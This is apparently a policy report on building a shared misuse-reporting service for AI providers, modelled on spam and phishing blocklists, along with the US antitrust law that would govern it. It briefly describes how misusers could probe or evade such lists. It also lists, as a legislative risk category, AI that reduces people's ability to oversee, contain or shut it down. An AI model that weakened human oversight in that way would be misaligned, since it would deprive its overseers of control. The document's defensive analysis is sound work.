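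Attackers would also look for places where providers did not check the list. A provider might check people who sign up for its chatbot but not those who use its models through a reseller. As with Google's mobile gap, the threat would be on the list but would not be blocked where it mattered. Attackers could also move to a provider outside the service or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The list could not stop them in either case, so its value would depend partly on how much less useful those alternatives were.

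Many businesses build products on another company's AI model, and they could be easy to frame. The model's provider may see all of a product's requests as coming from one account, so if a rival used the product to send requests that break the provider's rules, the business would look responsible. As with the Tor relays, the provider would have accurate records of harmful activity but would attribute it to the wrong party. The owners of accounts stolen by groups like Storm-2139 face the same risk.

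### Defences for an AI service

Checking contributors' identities should work better for AI providers than it did for PhishTank or VirusTotal. A service with a few corporate members can require each one to sign its reports, which prevents anonymous outsiders from submitting false ones. Signing does not help if an attacker steals a member's credentials or tricks an honest member into submitting a false report.

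Members should record how they connected a person to the activity. A phone number typed into a form is weak evidence because it may belong to anyone. A user who entered a code sent to the phone probably had access to that phone at the time. Before reporting a business account, the provider should ask the business for its records, which may show that one of its customers sent the requests. A second provider's report should count as confirmation only if it contains new evidence.

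The service could also limit how many accounts one member can add without review. Suppose a member normally sends 200 reports a day and an attacker uses its credentials to send 50,000. If the service accepted 1,000 a day automatically and held the rest, the attacker could harm at most 1,000 people on the first day instead of 50,000. The cap would also slow a legitimate response to a network with thousands of accounts, so a reviewer should be able to lift it after checking a sample.

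A cap limits the damage from bad reports, but the service must also avoid depending too much on one member's good reports. Google's September results suggest how much coverage can disappear when one contributor's system breaks. The service could watch for sudden falls as well as sudden rises in each member's reports, and after a fall ask the member whether misuse had declined.

Expiry dates should apply to the whole list as well as to each report. Osirusoft was still causing mail to bounce years after its data became worthless, because nothing made mail servers stop using it. An AI service could sign each update and set it to expire after, say, two days. If no new update arrived by then, members would stop taking automatic action on the old one. The signature would let members reject false lists sent from a hijacked server. However, an attacker who kept the service offline for more than two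 days would stop all automatic action based on the list, so members would need a backup way to receive updates.

Delaying some bans would make it harder for attackers to test the list. A provider could ban an account at a random time within two weeks of a match, so that an attacker would have to keep each test account open and could not easily tell which detail had triggered the ban. Meanwhile, the provider could watch the account and block dangerous requests. Delay is reasonable for a suspected fake-review scheme but not for someone attacking a hospital. The provider should still tell the customer about the ban when it takes effect.

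Distributed hosting would only partly suit an AI service. The service would have far fewer recipients than Spamhaus, so it could send updates to members over private connections and let them check their own copies. A flood of public traffic would then have little effect on the list. But theft would be a greater concern than it is for spam blocklists, which are of little use to a thief, because a stolen copy could reveal which accounts investigators had found and perhaps who owned them. Each extra copy adds another place to steal the list from, so keyed hashes and a few well-protected backups would suit this service better than a large network of public mirrors.

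The appeals system would need separate protection, because it has to remain open to the public. During the attacks on Osirusoft and Spamhaus, listed people could not appeal, even when the list kept working. Letting customers appeal to the provider that banned them would also help, because an attack on the shared service would not cut them all off at once. Members should also stop adding permanent bans while the service cannot review them.

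The defences against cloaking don't transfer well to AI providers, because a second provider cannot rescan a conversation and the evidence for a report is often private. An outside reviewer can do some of this checking, but much more slowly than a scanner.

AI providers could adapt planted tests. With the members' permission, a testing team could open fictional accounts, send harmless requests that follow the pattern of a known scam, and measure how long each member takes to notice. The team would test the chatbot, the programming interface and resellers separately, to find gaps like the one on mobile phones. As Kaspersky did with harmless files, the team could also enter a false report about a fictional account to see which members ban the account without checking. The team should use only details that belong to it, so that a copied ban could not affect a real person.

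### How much should the service keep secret?

Attackers benefit from knowing how a service works. The phishing kits that blocked research institutions show that criminals collect this information and reuse each other's work. An AI service therefore has a strong reason to keep its detection patterns and its list secret, since publishing the patterns or letting anyone search the list would save misusers the trouble of testing their accounts.

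However, operators often miss faults that outsiders find. PhishFarm revealed that blocking had failed in mobile browsers, and its successor found the broken system at PayPal. Kaspersky's experiment also worked because VirusTotal showed each company's verdict. If the verdicts had been secret, users would have found it harder to discover that several products were repeating one company's label.

Spamhaus argues in its answers about the 2013 attack that its users hold it accountable, because they would quickly leave if it told them to block mail they wanted. This probably works for large mistakes, since people complain when expected messages do not arrive. It would work less well for a service for AI providers, because a provider with 100 million customers would hardly notice losing a few hundred innocent ones and might assume that their complaints came from scammers.

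A service could resolve much of this conflict by publishing its listing criteria, error rates and test results while keeping individual entries and detection methods secret. Outside researchers could examine the secret parts under an agreement that allowed them to publish their conclusions. The service and its reviewers should know who the contributors are, even if the public sees only totals, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether one member is responsible for most of the mistakes.

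The agreement should also set a deadline for publishing faults. Oest and colleagues told the affected companies about the weaknesses they had found, and PayPal and Opera made repairs. The researchers also told Bitly, a link-shortening company, that it had become worse at disabling harmful links, but Bitly never replied. A deadline would give members time to fix a fault before attackers read about it, but members could not keep the fault secret by ignoring the researchers.

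## Deciding who runs the service and who pays

An agreement with outside researchers lasts only as long as the operator honours it, and the operator can also sell or close the service. The older services had very different owners and sources of funding.

| Service | Who pays | Who decides listings | Who can overrule them | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing | Google, which also sells a commercial version | Google's classifier and employees | Google | The status of one site at a time, and summary statistics |
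| PhishTank | OpenDNS, then Cisco | Members, by vote | Members, in a new vote | Reports and current verdicts, but no record of reversals |
| Spamhaus | Mainly large and commercial users | Investigators and automated systems | Spamhaus | The criteria, and the status of one address at a time |
| SORBS (closed in 2024) | Its owners, GFI and later Proofpoint | Its administrators | Its administrators | Which of its lists an address was on |
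| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Each member, for its own users | The same member | Occasional updates without counts |

None of them gives an outsider the power to reverse a decision. StopBadware's reviews of malware listings came closest.

### What became of each arrangement

Safe Browsing has the most secure funding because Google needs the list for its own browser, search engine and email. Other developers can use it free for non-commercial purposes, but anyone who wants to make money from the data is directed to a paid product called Web Risk. Free users get a default quota of lookups, and Google reviews requests for more. Browser makers that use the list have no vote on what goes into it, and replacing it would be a huge job.

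Cisco has owned PhishTank since it bought OpenDNS in 2015, and has kept the site online and free. PhishTank's volunteer members vote on whether a web page is phishing, but they control little else. They cannot make Cisco reopen registration or spend money on the software.

Spamhaus charged some users for a direct copy of its data but kept ordinary lookups free. In 2004 its founder, Steve Linford, announced that large internet providers and corporations would pay between $190 and $14,500 a year for the copy, according to *On Futureproofing Spamhaus* (BMcWilliams, 2004). For a provider with 100,000 mailboxes, even the top fee came to less than 15 cents per mailbox a year, and the provider saved on storage and bandwidth.

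Today the non-profit Spamhaus Project does the research, and a British partner company, Spamhaus Technology, sells fast, high-volume access. Spamhaus still offers its older blocklists for free. A great advantage of this arrangement is that the money comes from organisations that use the list to filter mail. They lose wanted messages when the list is wrong, so they have a reason to complain or stop paying.

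The division between the two organisations is harder to judge from outside. Spamhaus Technology's *About Us* describes the company as "uncompromised by commercial bias", but also lists as affiliates Mailkit, an email marketing platform, and Validity, which helps companies get their marketing email delivered. Firms like these have customers who strongly want to stay off the lists. An outside auditor should be able to examine such connections, though they are not evidence of favouritism.

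Spamhaus' *Terms & Conditions* make such an examination difficult. They ban scraping and automated analysis of the website, including analysis to find patterns or trends, so a researcher would need permission to estimate the false positive rate that way. They also exclude liability for relying on the site's content as far as the law allows.

Two other early lists ended up with security companies. A commenter on BMcWilliams' post recalled that MAPS, the organisation behind the original Realtime Blackhole List, began charging in July 2001, with exemptions for educational users and people running a single system. Trend Micro later bought MAPS. Michelle Sullivan founded SORBS, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System, in Australia in 2001. It passed to GFI and then to Proofpoint, which sells email security.

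Proofpoint closed SORBS on 5 June 2024. It cited "various factors impacting the service's sustainability" in a statement reproduced in *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024), but gave no details. According to heise's *Blocked out*, Sullivan lost her job, and spammers were reportedly trying to get hold of the domain. She had thanked Proofpoint for keeping the list going for 13 years. Corporate ownership had therefore probably prolonged the list's life, but it also allowed one company to close it without having to explain why.

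In a membership body, the companies that use the information pay for the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations on AI security, so its members can afford to support shared work. But the six member companies supply both the money and the information, and they also decide how to act on that information. A customer who loses an account because of it has no representative in the Forum.

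### Operators that compete with the people they list

Immich, the photo program whose sites Google flagged twice in 2025, is an alternative to Google Photos. Nothing suggests that this influenced the listing, but Google made the listing, judged the appeal and owned the competing product. Even if Google behaved perfectly, Immich had no independent way to confirm that.

The conflict would be sharper in AI because the leading developers sell similar products to the same customers. If one of them ran the shared service, it would have a commercial reason to accept weak evidence against a start-up building a rival model, and it might be slow to list one of its own large customers. Publishing the criteria would help, but only someone who could read the evidence in both cases could tell if the operator had applied them differently.

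A simple precaution is to keep the operator's employees off cases that involve its competitors or customers and have an outside reviewer decide them. If one AI company ran the service, these might be most of the difficult cases, which is a good argument against that arrangement.

### Charging people to leave the list

Some blocklists have asked the people they list for money. An early SORBS rule, quoted by Paul G (2005) in *sorbs.net*, required listed senders to give $50 to an approved charity for each spam message SORBS had received. SORBS called this a fine. A company whose hijacked server had sent 100 messages to SORBS' spam traps would have owed $5,000.

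Sullivan (2006) explained in *sorbs blacklisting scam* that the sender paid the charity directly, not SORBS. SORBS checked the receipt, although some people sent fake ones. A charity itself had been asked to pay only once, and SORBS waived the payment after the charity fixed the problem.

The rule was also less strict than it looked. In 2010, SORBS' website still said that it would delist addresses used for spam "only" after a $50 donation. Sullivan (2010), in *Network Operators Unite Against SORBS*, wrote that the rule existed so that administrators could refuse people who were not "playing the game", and that they had never advertised this because everyone would have demanded free delisting. Giving the money to charity removed the profit motive, but the secrecy was unfair to people who believed the website and paid when they might have avoided the donation by arguing.

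UCEPROTECT, another spam blocklist, removes an address automatically and for free seven days after the last abuse, but charges those who want to have it removed sooner. In 2021 it charged 89 Swiss francs for a single address and up to 449 francs for its broadest type of listing.

UCEPROTECT (2011) defended the fee in an official statement, arguing that people ignore their security failures unless those failures cost them something. It said it was easy to find addresses on PSBL, a blocklist with free self-removal, that had been removed 40 to 50 times in a year and relisted within two or three days. It said those removed from its own list rarely returned.

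Although repeated relisting shows that many people ask for removal without repairing anything, free removals do little damage if the list catches those people again within days, and they let innocent people off immediately. Paying a fee also shows only that someone has the money, not that they have repaired their server, and someone who repairs a server but does not pay still has to wait a week.

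The educational argument is weakest for UCEPROTECT's broader lists, which can cover an internet provider's entire network. A customer listed because neighbours sent spam has nothing to fix. An operator that sells exemptions to such customers earns more when it lists more innocent people. In *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*, a discussion among network operators started by Bukauskas (2021), one participant pointed out that a customer in this position could buy an exemption from UCEPROTECT for 25 francs a month or 90 francs for two years.

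Bukauskas tried the exemption service. He wrote that he began a payment and closed the page without entering any card details, and that UCEPROTECT then listed his home connection for "Payment attempts with invalid credit cards." This is one person's account, but it persuaded Esa Laitinen, who had been defending UCEPROTECT in the discussion, to withdraw what he had written.

UCEPROTECT's operators are also hard to hold to account because they keep their location secret. They have a serious reason, since according to a statement on their website, somebody sent them a dead rat with the message "You are next!" An AI service might need to protect its investigators in the same way, but it could still publish its directors' names and its legal address.

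Other organisations can make a disputed list look respectable by displaying it. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, showed results from only UCEPROTECT and Spamhaus in one of its public tools. It said this was not an endorsement. After the complaints, Teuschel (2021) announced for RIPE NCC that volunteer experts would help vet a wider selection of lists. Practitioners who commented on RIPEstat's *Project Blocklists 2021* (2021) wanted lists to provide evidence for their entries and to remove entries automatically some time after the last spam.

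An AI service should never charge for an appeal or for a faster one. A business whose product had stopped working might pay thousands of dollars for a review within the hour, and the service would then profit from its own mistakes and from slow free reviews. The service can instead review the cases where customers face the most harm first, and recover the cost from its members.

### Free-riding and VirusTotal's rule

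Charging recipients does not solve free-riding, which the take-down companies gave as a reason not to share. VirusTotal had the same problem with antivirus companies. Raimund Genes of Trend Micro said that some smaller companies used VirusTotal's results in place of their own detection files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*. These companies could sell a product that depended on their competitors' analysis without contributing any of their own.

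VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (May 2016) announced a reciprocity rule. A scanning company had to add its own scanner to the public site to receive other scanners' results through VirusTotal's programming interface. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the antivirus industry's testing standards. Genes wrote in *All in for security* that this mostly affected newer "next-gen" companies, since the traditional ones had generally contributed their scanners from the beginning.

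Palo Alto Networks (2016) assured customers that the rule restricted access to other companies' verdicts and that subscribers could still get all the file samples. A company that contributed no verdicts could therefore still analyze the samples itself. AI providers could not easily copy this division, because their raw evidence is people's conversations, which are more sensitive than the verdicts.

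Reciprocity also does not prevent a company from connecting a scanner that mostly repeats what other scanners have reported. VirusTotal dealt with this separately by telling companies not to use its data automatically as their main reason for blacklisting a file, and by threatening to cut off those that refused to comply with its terms.

Small AI developers would have trouble with a rule based on the number of reports. In the earlier example, a provider with 100 million accounts correctly confirmed 810 misusers. At the same rate, a developer with one million accounts would confirm about eight. It would receive about a hundred times as many reports as it sent, however hard it tried. A minimum quota might tempt it to send weak reports to keep its access.

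Yet small developers may have the most to gain, since they have fewer investigators and less history to compare a new account with. Excluding them could also harm everyone else, because people banned by the large providers could easily move to the small developers' services. It would also raise questions of competition law.

A fairer rule would require members to do certain things, whatever their size. Each would have to:

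- report the serious cases it finds that meet the shared criteria
- tell the service what it found after each match
- answer appeals and withdraw bad reports on time
- let an outside reviewer check a sample of its decisions

The second duty is useful even when a company never discovers a case itself. If a small developer investigates 50 matches and finds supporting evidence in only five, that suggests the reports are weak or the service is matching the wrong people. Large providers get some benefit in return for their work, though probably less than they contribute.

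Fees could rise with revenue, as Spamhaus charges large users and serves small ones for free. Security requirements should be no looser for small members, because a thief could steal the list from any careless member. A small developer could check customers through the service's keyed lookup without holding a copy of the list. The service would also need to verify that an applicant runs an AI product, because a criminal group could otherwise set up a company and join to see who had been caught.

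### Rules for running a list, and for closing one

RFC 6471, by Lewis and Sergeant, is the closest thing to a rulebook for blocklists. It is advice from an anti-spam research group, so the main penalty for operators who ignore it is that mail administrators may stop using their lists.

Lewis and Sergeant let operators choose any criteria, provided they publish and follow them. They even accept "spite listings", in which an operator lists someone for insulting the operator, if the practice is disclosed. That may be tolerable for spam, where administrators can choose among hundreds of lists. It would be far too permissive for a service used by most of the leading AI providers, because disclosure does not help a customer who has no alternative.

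Their rules on removal carry over much better. An operator should reply to a removal request within two days and must do so within seven. The conditions for removal should relate to the reason for the listing, with no extra obstacles once the listed party has met them. The list must not block removal requests, which could easily happen when people send them by email. For an AI provider, this means a banned customer must be able to appeal without logging in to the banned account.

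They also recommend keeping an audit trail for every listing and leaving details such as spam trap locations out of the public version. If a detection method goes wrong, the operator should remove every entry it might have affected, including those that are only slightly doubtful. They oppose accepting fees or donations for delisting or faster handling. UCEPROTECT asked them to delete their advice against using lists that charge, but they kept it.

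The most unusual part of the guidance concerns closing a list, because a dead blocklist can block everyone. Osirusoft's operator caused this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident:

1. The operator closes the list and lets its domain name expire.
2. A domain dealer buys the name and sets it up so that every address under it leads to a page of advertisements.
3. A mail server that nobody has updated looks up a sender as `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. The name now exists, and the answer is the address of the advertising page.
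4. A properly written mail server would ignore this answer, because real listings return an address beginning with 127. But some servers treat any answer as a listing, so they reject the message, and every other message too.

A malicious buyer could do the same deliberately. Lewis and Sergeant therefore tell operators to keep the domain indefinitely, announce the closure at least a month ahead, and never list the whole internet. They suggest directing lookups to addresses where no machine exists. The mail server's lookups then time out and the mail still arrives, but the administrator may notice the delay and suspect that something is wrong.

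SORBS followed some of this advice. Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* (2024) reported that all 18 lists had been emptied, so servers that still consulted them would let more spam through but would not reject all mail. Sullivan's notice, *sorbs is gone* (2024), said the domain would move to dedicated "decommissioning" servers within weeks. But it also said the closure was "effective immediately(ish)", which gave administrators very little warning.

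An AI service would have to decide what happens to its data, as well as its domain, when it closes. If the operator went bankrupt, a list of people accused of fraud might be one of its few remaining assets. The founding agreement should forbid selling the data, require the operator to destroy it along with the secret keys, and set aside enough money to run the appeals process for several months after the closure. Members would also have to review any bans based mainly on the service's reports, because soon nobody would be left to correct those reports.

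### The options for AI

One dominant provider could run the service and pay for it. Google would be the obvious candidate, since it already runs Safe Browsing and VirusTotal and develops leading AI models. It could build the service quickly, fund it from its ordinary budget and let small developers use it for free. But Google does not dominate AI as it does the market for lists of dangerous websites. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to send evidence about their customers to a direct competitor, and would probably send as little as possible. The service would also depend on Google's continued interest, as SORBS depended on Proofpoint's.

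The Frontier Model Forum already has a signed agreement, a private channel and staff whom its members trust. Meserole, who runs the Forum, has an obvious interest in recommending existing channels over new ones, but the slow progress of the Forum's plan to include outside companies suggests that trust does take time to build. The Forum would need to admit more developers, publish figures and accept outside review of disputed cases before it could fairly handle reports about individuals.

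**A new independent body** could run the service, with a board on which AI companies were a minority and security researchers, consumer groups and small developers also had seats. The cost would be modest. Spamhaus had 38 employees in 2021. If an AI service employed 40 people at an assumed total cost of $200,000 each, it would need $8 million a year, or about $1.3 million from each of the Forum's six members.

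The harder problem is keeping members paying and sending evidence when the body annoys them. StopBadware was also independent, and it closed. Members could sign contracts that commit them to five years of funding at a time and require two years' notice before leaving. That could secure the fees, but it wouldn't make a reluctant company send useful reports.

**A government-linked centre** could build on the small voluntary programmes that US agencies already run, and its funding would not depend on pleasing AI companies. However, Meserole notes that companies need to know when sensitive information they give to an agency might become public. Customers worry that reports meant to prevent fraud could become a way for the state to see their conversations. Hosting the service in a US centre would also be difficult for developers and users in other countries, and a change of government could alter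 the centre's purpose.

The best choice depends on what the service handles. The Forum is a sensible place to share jailbreaks and other weaknesses in models, because doing so doesn't involve accusing anyone. Reports that could lead to someone losing their account need an independent body, even if it covers only one kind of misuse at first, such as organised fraud. Governments could send leads to that body and receive reports of serious crimes through ordinary legal channels, without controlling the list.

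Whoever runs the service should publish an annual report with the same items each year, so that people can compare them. Besides figures on signals, resulting actions and appeals, it should include:

- income by source, and the share that comes from the largest funder
- the directors, and any AI companies that employ or fund them
- changes to the listing criteria, and who approved them
- the error rate in a random sample of reports, and the number of reports withdrawn

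- cases in which a member reported a competitor or someone who had publicly criticised it, and what the reviewer decided
- government requests to see, add or remove information
- major failures, and how many customers they affected
- how many months the service could continue if its largest funder left

An outside auditor should check the figures, because an operator that counts only the complaints it accepts can make almost any service look accurate. The service should combine categories that are too small to publish separately, or publish their totals for several years at a time. If only two people appealed against a report of weapons work in one year, for example, a separate figure might let an employer or journalist work out what one of them was accused of.

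## Staying within competition law

A shared service would put competing companies in regular contact about customers they distrust. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may agree on. The main US rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements between two or more companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An AI provider acting alone may refuse a customer for almost any reason, but providers that agree to refuse the same customer may have to justify that agreement in court. Regulators can bring cases, and customers and rivals can sue for three times what an unlawful agreement cost them.

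### Sharing information, refusing customers and slowing products

US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", however good the companies' reasons were. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether a less restrictive arrangement would have worked.

| What the companies do | Example | How US courts usually judge it |
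|---|---|---|
| Exchange threat information | One provider sends the others a scam group's web addresses | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if the information does not concern prices or business plans |
| Agree to refuse a customer (a group boycott) | Six providers promise to ban everyone on a list | Sometimes per se illegal, especially if powerful companies shut out a competitor; otherwise rule of reason |
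| Agree to slow products | Four developers promise to hold back new models for six months | Possibly per se illegal as a limit on output, and hard to defend even under the rule of reason |

A 1925 Supreme Court case about cement is a close precedent for sharing fraud signals. Cement makers let builders reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price without having to take all of it. Some builders reserved cement for the same job with several makers, so they could take the extra if the price rose. The makers' trade association circulated details of these contracts to help its members spot duplicates and refuse to supply the surplus. It also circulated the names of customers who were late in paying. The Court found this lawful, and noted that nobody had proved an agreement about how members would treat the customers on the list.

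Sharing commercial details is much riskier. In 1969 the Court ruled against cardboard-box makers that had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. A misuse report that mentioned a banned business's discount or its next product would give competitors similar information, and recipients would rarely need those details to investigate a scam.

The leading boycott case involved copying uncomfortably similar to distillation. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, kept a card index with red cards for shops that members should not supply, and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unlawful even if copying was itself a legal wrong. The tribunals did not help the guild, because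 the Court objected to a private group setting up its own system of trial and punishment. AI developers that jointly refused to serve a company that had copied their models would face the same objection, even if their appeals process was fair.

Since the 1980s the Court has applied the per se rule to fewer boycotts. In 1985 it declined to apply the rule to a stationery cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. A year later it said the rule had generally applied to powerful companies that boycott customers or suppliers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. A romance scammer does not compete with any AI provider, so a court would probably judge a joint refusal to serve one under the rule of reason. A joint refusal to serve a start-up building a rival model would be far riskier legally,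 particularly if the members controlled most of the leading models.

The main obstacle to agreements to slow products is the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The society had forbidden its members to submit competing price bids, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

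### Why each provider should decide for itself

Suppose the shared service wrongly reports a small company that has built its product on AI models. If six providers have promised to ban everyone it reports, the company loses all six suppliers at once, and the membership contract proves that they agreed to act together. If each provider decides for itself, perhaps two ban the company, three limit its access and one finds nothing wrong. To win a boycott case, the company would then have to prove that the providers had secretly coordinated.

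Spam blocklists already divide responsibility this way, since the operator offers an opinion and each mail administrator decides what to do with it. But putting "independent discretion" in the membership contract is not enough, because courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter demanding new terms, and each could see from the letter that the others had received it too. The distributors then made similar changes. The Supreme Court accepted this as evidence of an agreement, even without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other. A service would risk the same inference if it sent every provider the same report marked "recommended action: ban".

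Similar decisions alone do not prove an agreement, especially when each company had its own reason to act. Any provider has reason to ban a hacker it finds in its own logs. The service can help its members show that they acted independently by following a few rules:

- Reports give evidence and a level of confidence, but do not recommend a response.
- Nobody penalises a member for keeping a listed customer.
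- Each member records what it found on its own systems and why it acted.
- Members do not discuss in advance how they will treat a particular customer.
- Reports leave out spending, contract terms and product plans.

Members can still agree on common rules for correcting errors, such as when to withdraw a report or how fast to answer an appeal. These rules are also agreements, but they make it harder to exclude a customer by mistake. Requiring every member to suspend each listed account automatically, even for a day, is riskier than letting each member choose its own settings. However, if members can choose, a scammer banned by five providers may carry on at the sixth.

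### What Congress and the agencies did for cybersecurity

Companies had the same worry about cybersecurity a decade ago, when their lawyers warned that sharing information about attacks with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, announced that antitrust law did not, and should not, prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. Schnabel and Crane recount this history in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article that argues for a similar law on AI.

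The 2014 statement gave companies some reassurance, but it gave only two federal agencies' view of the law. Customers, competitors and states could still sue. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging technical signs of a cyberattack, or by helping each other to prevent or investigate one, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes further protections, including some from liability and from regulators' use of the shared information.

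Schnabel and Crane think the Act may not have changed much about what was legal. They see its main benefit as clarity, because a company's lawyer could now approve an exchange without a long analysis.

The Act fits AI misuse poorly because it concerns attacks on computer systems. It would cover the address of a server that controls malware, even if the attacker wrote the malware with a chatbot. It would not normally cover a romance scammer who uses a chatbot to write love letters, or someone who asks for help growing a dangerous virus. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

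The Act has also been close to expiring for more than a year. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September 2026 in a spending law that President Trump signed on 3 February, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. In September, the House approved another extension to 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). The Act therefore appears to be in force in early December, with only days left unless Congress renews it again.

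A draft AI bill from June would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped hold up a long renewal. An AI service should not rely for legal protection on a law that may lapse every few months.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the US DOJ and FTC also issued general advice for competitors who wanted to work together, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines helped lawyers predict which projects the agencies would accept, though they did not mention AI. The agencies withdrew them in late 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies had neither offered nor planned a replacement.

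According to ProMarket, the two agencies opened a public inquiry in February 2026 to begin work on new guidance, and highlighted new technologies and data sharing. They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what they should contain. Several wanted the agencies to bring back "safe harbors", conditions under which companies can expect the agencies not to challenge them. One said that the case law on exchanging information had become less clear since the agencies dropped their earlier advice. By August the agencies had issued nothing on AI security, and in November experts were still asking for guidance on it.

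Legal uncertainty may stop projects before any regulator hears of them. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that companies narrow, delay or abandon collaborations because of legal doubt. Its example, taken from a Lawfare article, was a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only models that were already public. The article suggested that antitrust concerns might be limiting work on unreleased models. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from a competitor, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much the law matters.

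### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to do for AI what the 2015 Act did for cybersecurity. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides leading a House version. It would let companies exchange information or assistance about six "covered" risks:

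- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or "offensive cyber" weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
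- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies would have to exchange the information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, although an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. If two developers share evidence of distillation by a Chinese laboratory partly to protect their sales, a court would have to decide whether that commercial motive was insubstantial.

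The exemption would be an affirmative defence, meaning that a company using it would have to show that it more likely than not met these conditions. The bill therefore would not prevent a lawsuit, and a company might spend a long time in court before winning. It would need good records of why it shared each item.

Recipients could use the information only for a covered security purpose and would need "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For example, a provider could pass a report to its security team, but would risk losing the exemption if its sales team used the report to approach a competitor's customer.

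A separate provision of the bill covers agreements to delay or limit AI. Before acting, the companies would have to notify the head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The DOJ could not release the notice publicly, so customers might not know why a product was late. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that violated antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

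Ten days before introducing the bill, Schiff and Banks filed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record on 13 July 2026, protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay but not the agreement itself, which their later bill protects.

For ordinary exchanges of information, the bill rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotting, and sharing prices or costs. The 2015 Act has a nearly identical list but also rules out sharing customer lists and information about future competitive plans, which the bill's sponsors left out. A list of banned accounts is in a sense a customer list, so a company that relied on the 2015 Act to share one through a misuse service would have to argue that it was something else.

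### Testing the bill on three cases

In the first case, a provider finds a hacking group using its model to attack hospitals, and sends other providers the group's server addresses, malware fingerprints and typical prompts. The bill would probably protect this exchange, because the information concerns both cyber weapons and critical infrastructure. The 2015 Act, while it remains in force, probably protects sharing the addresses and fingerprints already, so the bill would mainly add protection for sharing the prompts and patterns of behaviour. Protection is less certain for sharing information about a group that steals shoppers' passwords with a simple program, because the bill does not define an "offensive cyber weapon".

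A fraudster's account details are much harder to fit into the bill. A provider might share the email address, phone number and payment card of a romance scammer in Cambodia, but none of the six risks includes romance scams. The risk about unauthorised access could apply if the scammer used stolen accounts, but only if that access also threatened one of the listed outcomes or benefited one of the four countries. The same report could therefore qualify if the scammer worked for the North Korean government but not if he worked for a private criminal gang.

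The list also omits most everyday misuse, including investment fraud, fake shops, harassment and child sexual abuse material. The omission would not make sharing signals about these illegal, because ordinary antitrust law would still apply and the cement case gives such sharing good support. But companies would get no new protection for the kind of misuse that probably produces most of their reports, and cautious lawyers might treat the list as the limit of what is safe.

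Finally, suppose six providers agree to ban every member of the hacking group. The sponsors' one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. The bill's text is less clear, because it excludes boycotts only from the provision on exchanging information. The provision on delays also covers agreements that limit the "use" of AI. The providers could argue that the ban limits the group's use of AI, and that they therefore need only notify the DOJ first.

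A court might reject that reading, since the provision seems to be about withholding models from everyone. Even if the argument worked, it would suit a single dangerous group better than thousands of accounts, because the notice must describe the specific risk and restriction. It would not help with a joint ban on scammers. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the boycott exclusion to both provisions, or by stating when companies may jointly refuse a named attacker.

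### Where the bill stands

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. The July amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means that senators had not rejected it and could still vote on it later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is uncertain whether the final law will include it. If neither bill becomes law with the exemption before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

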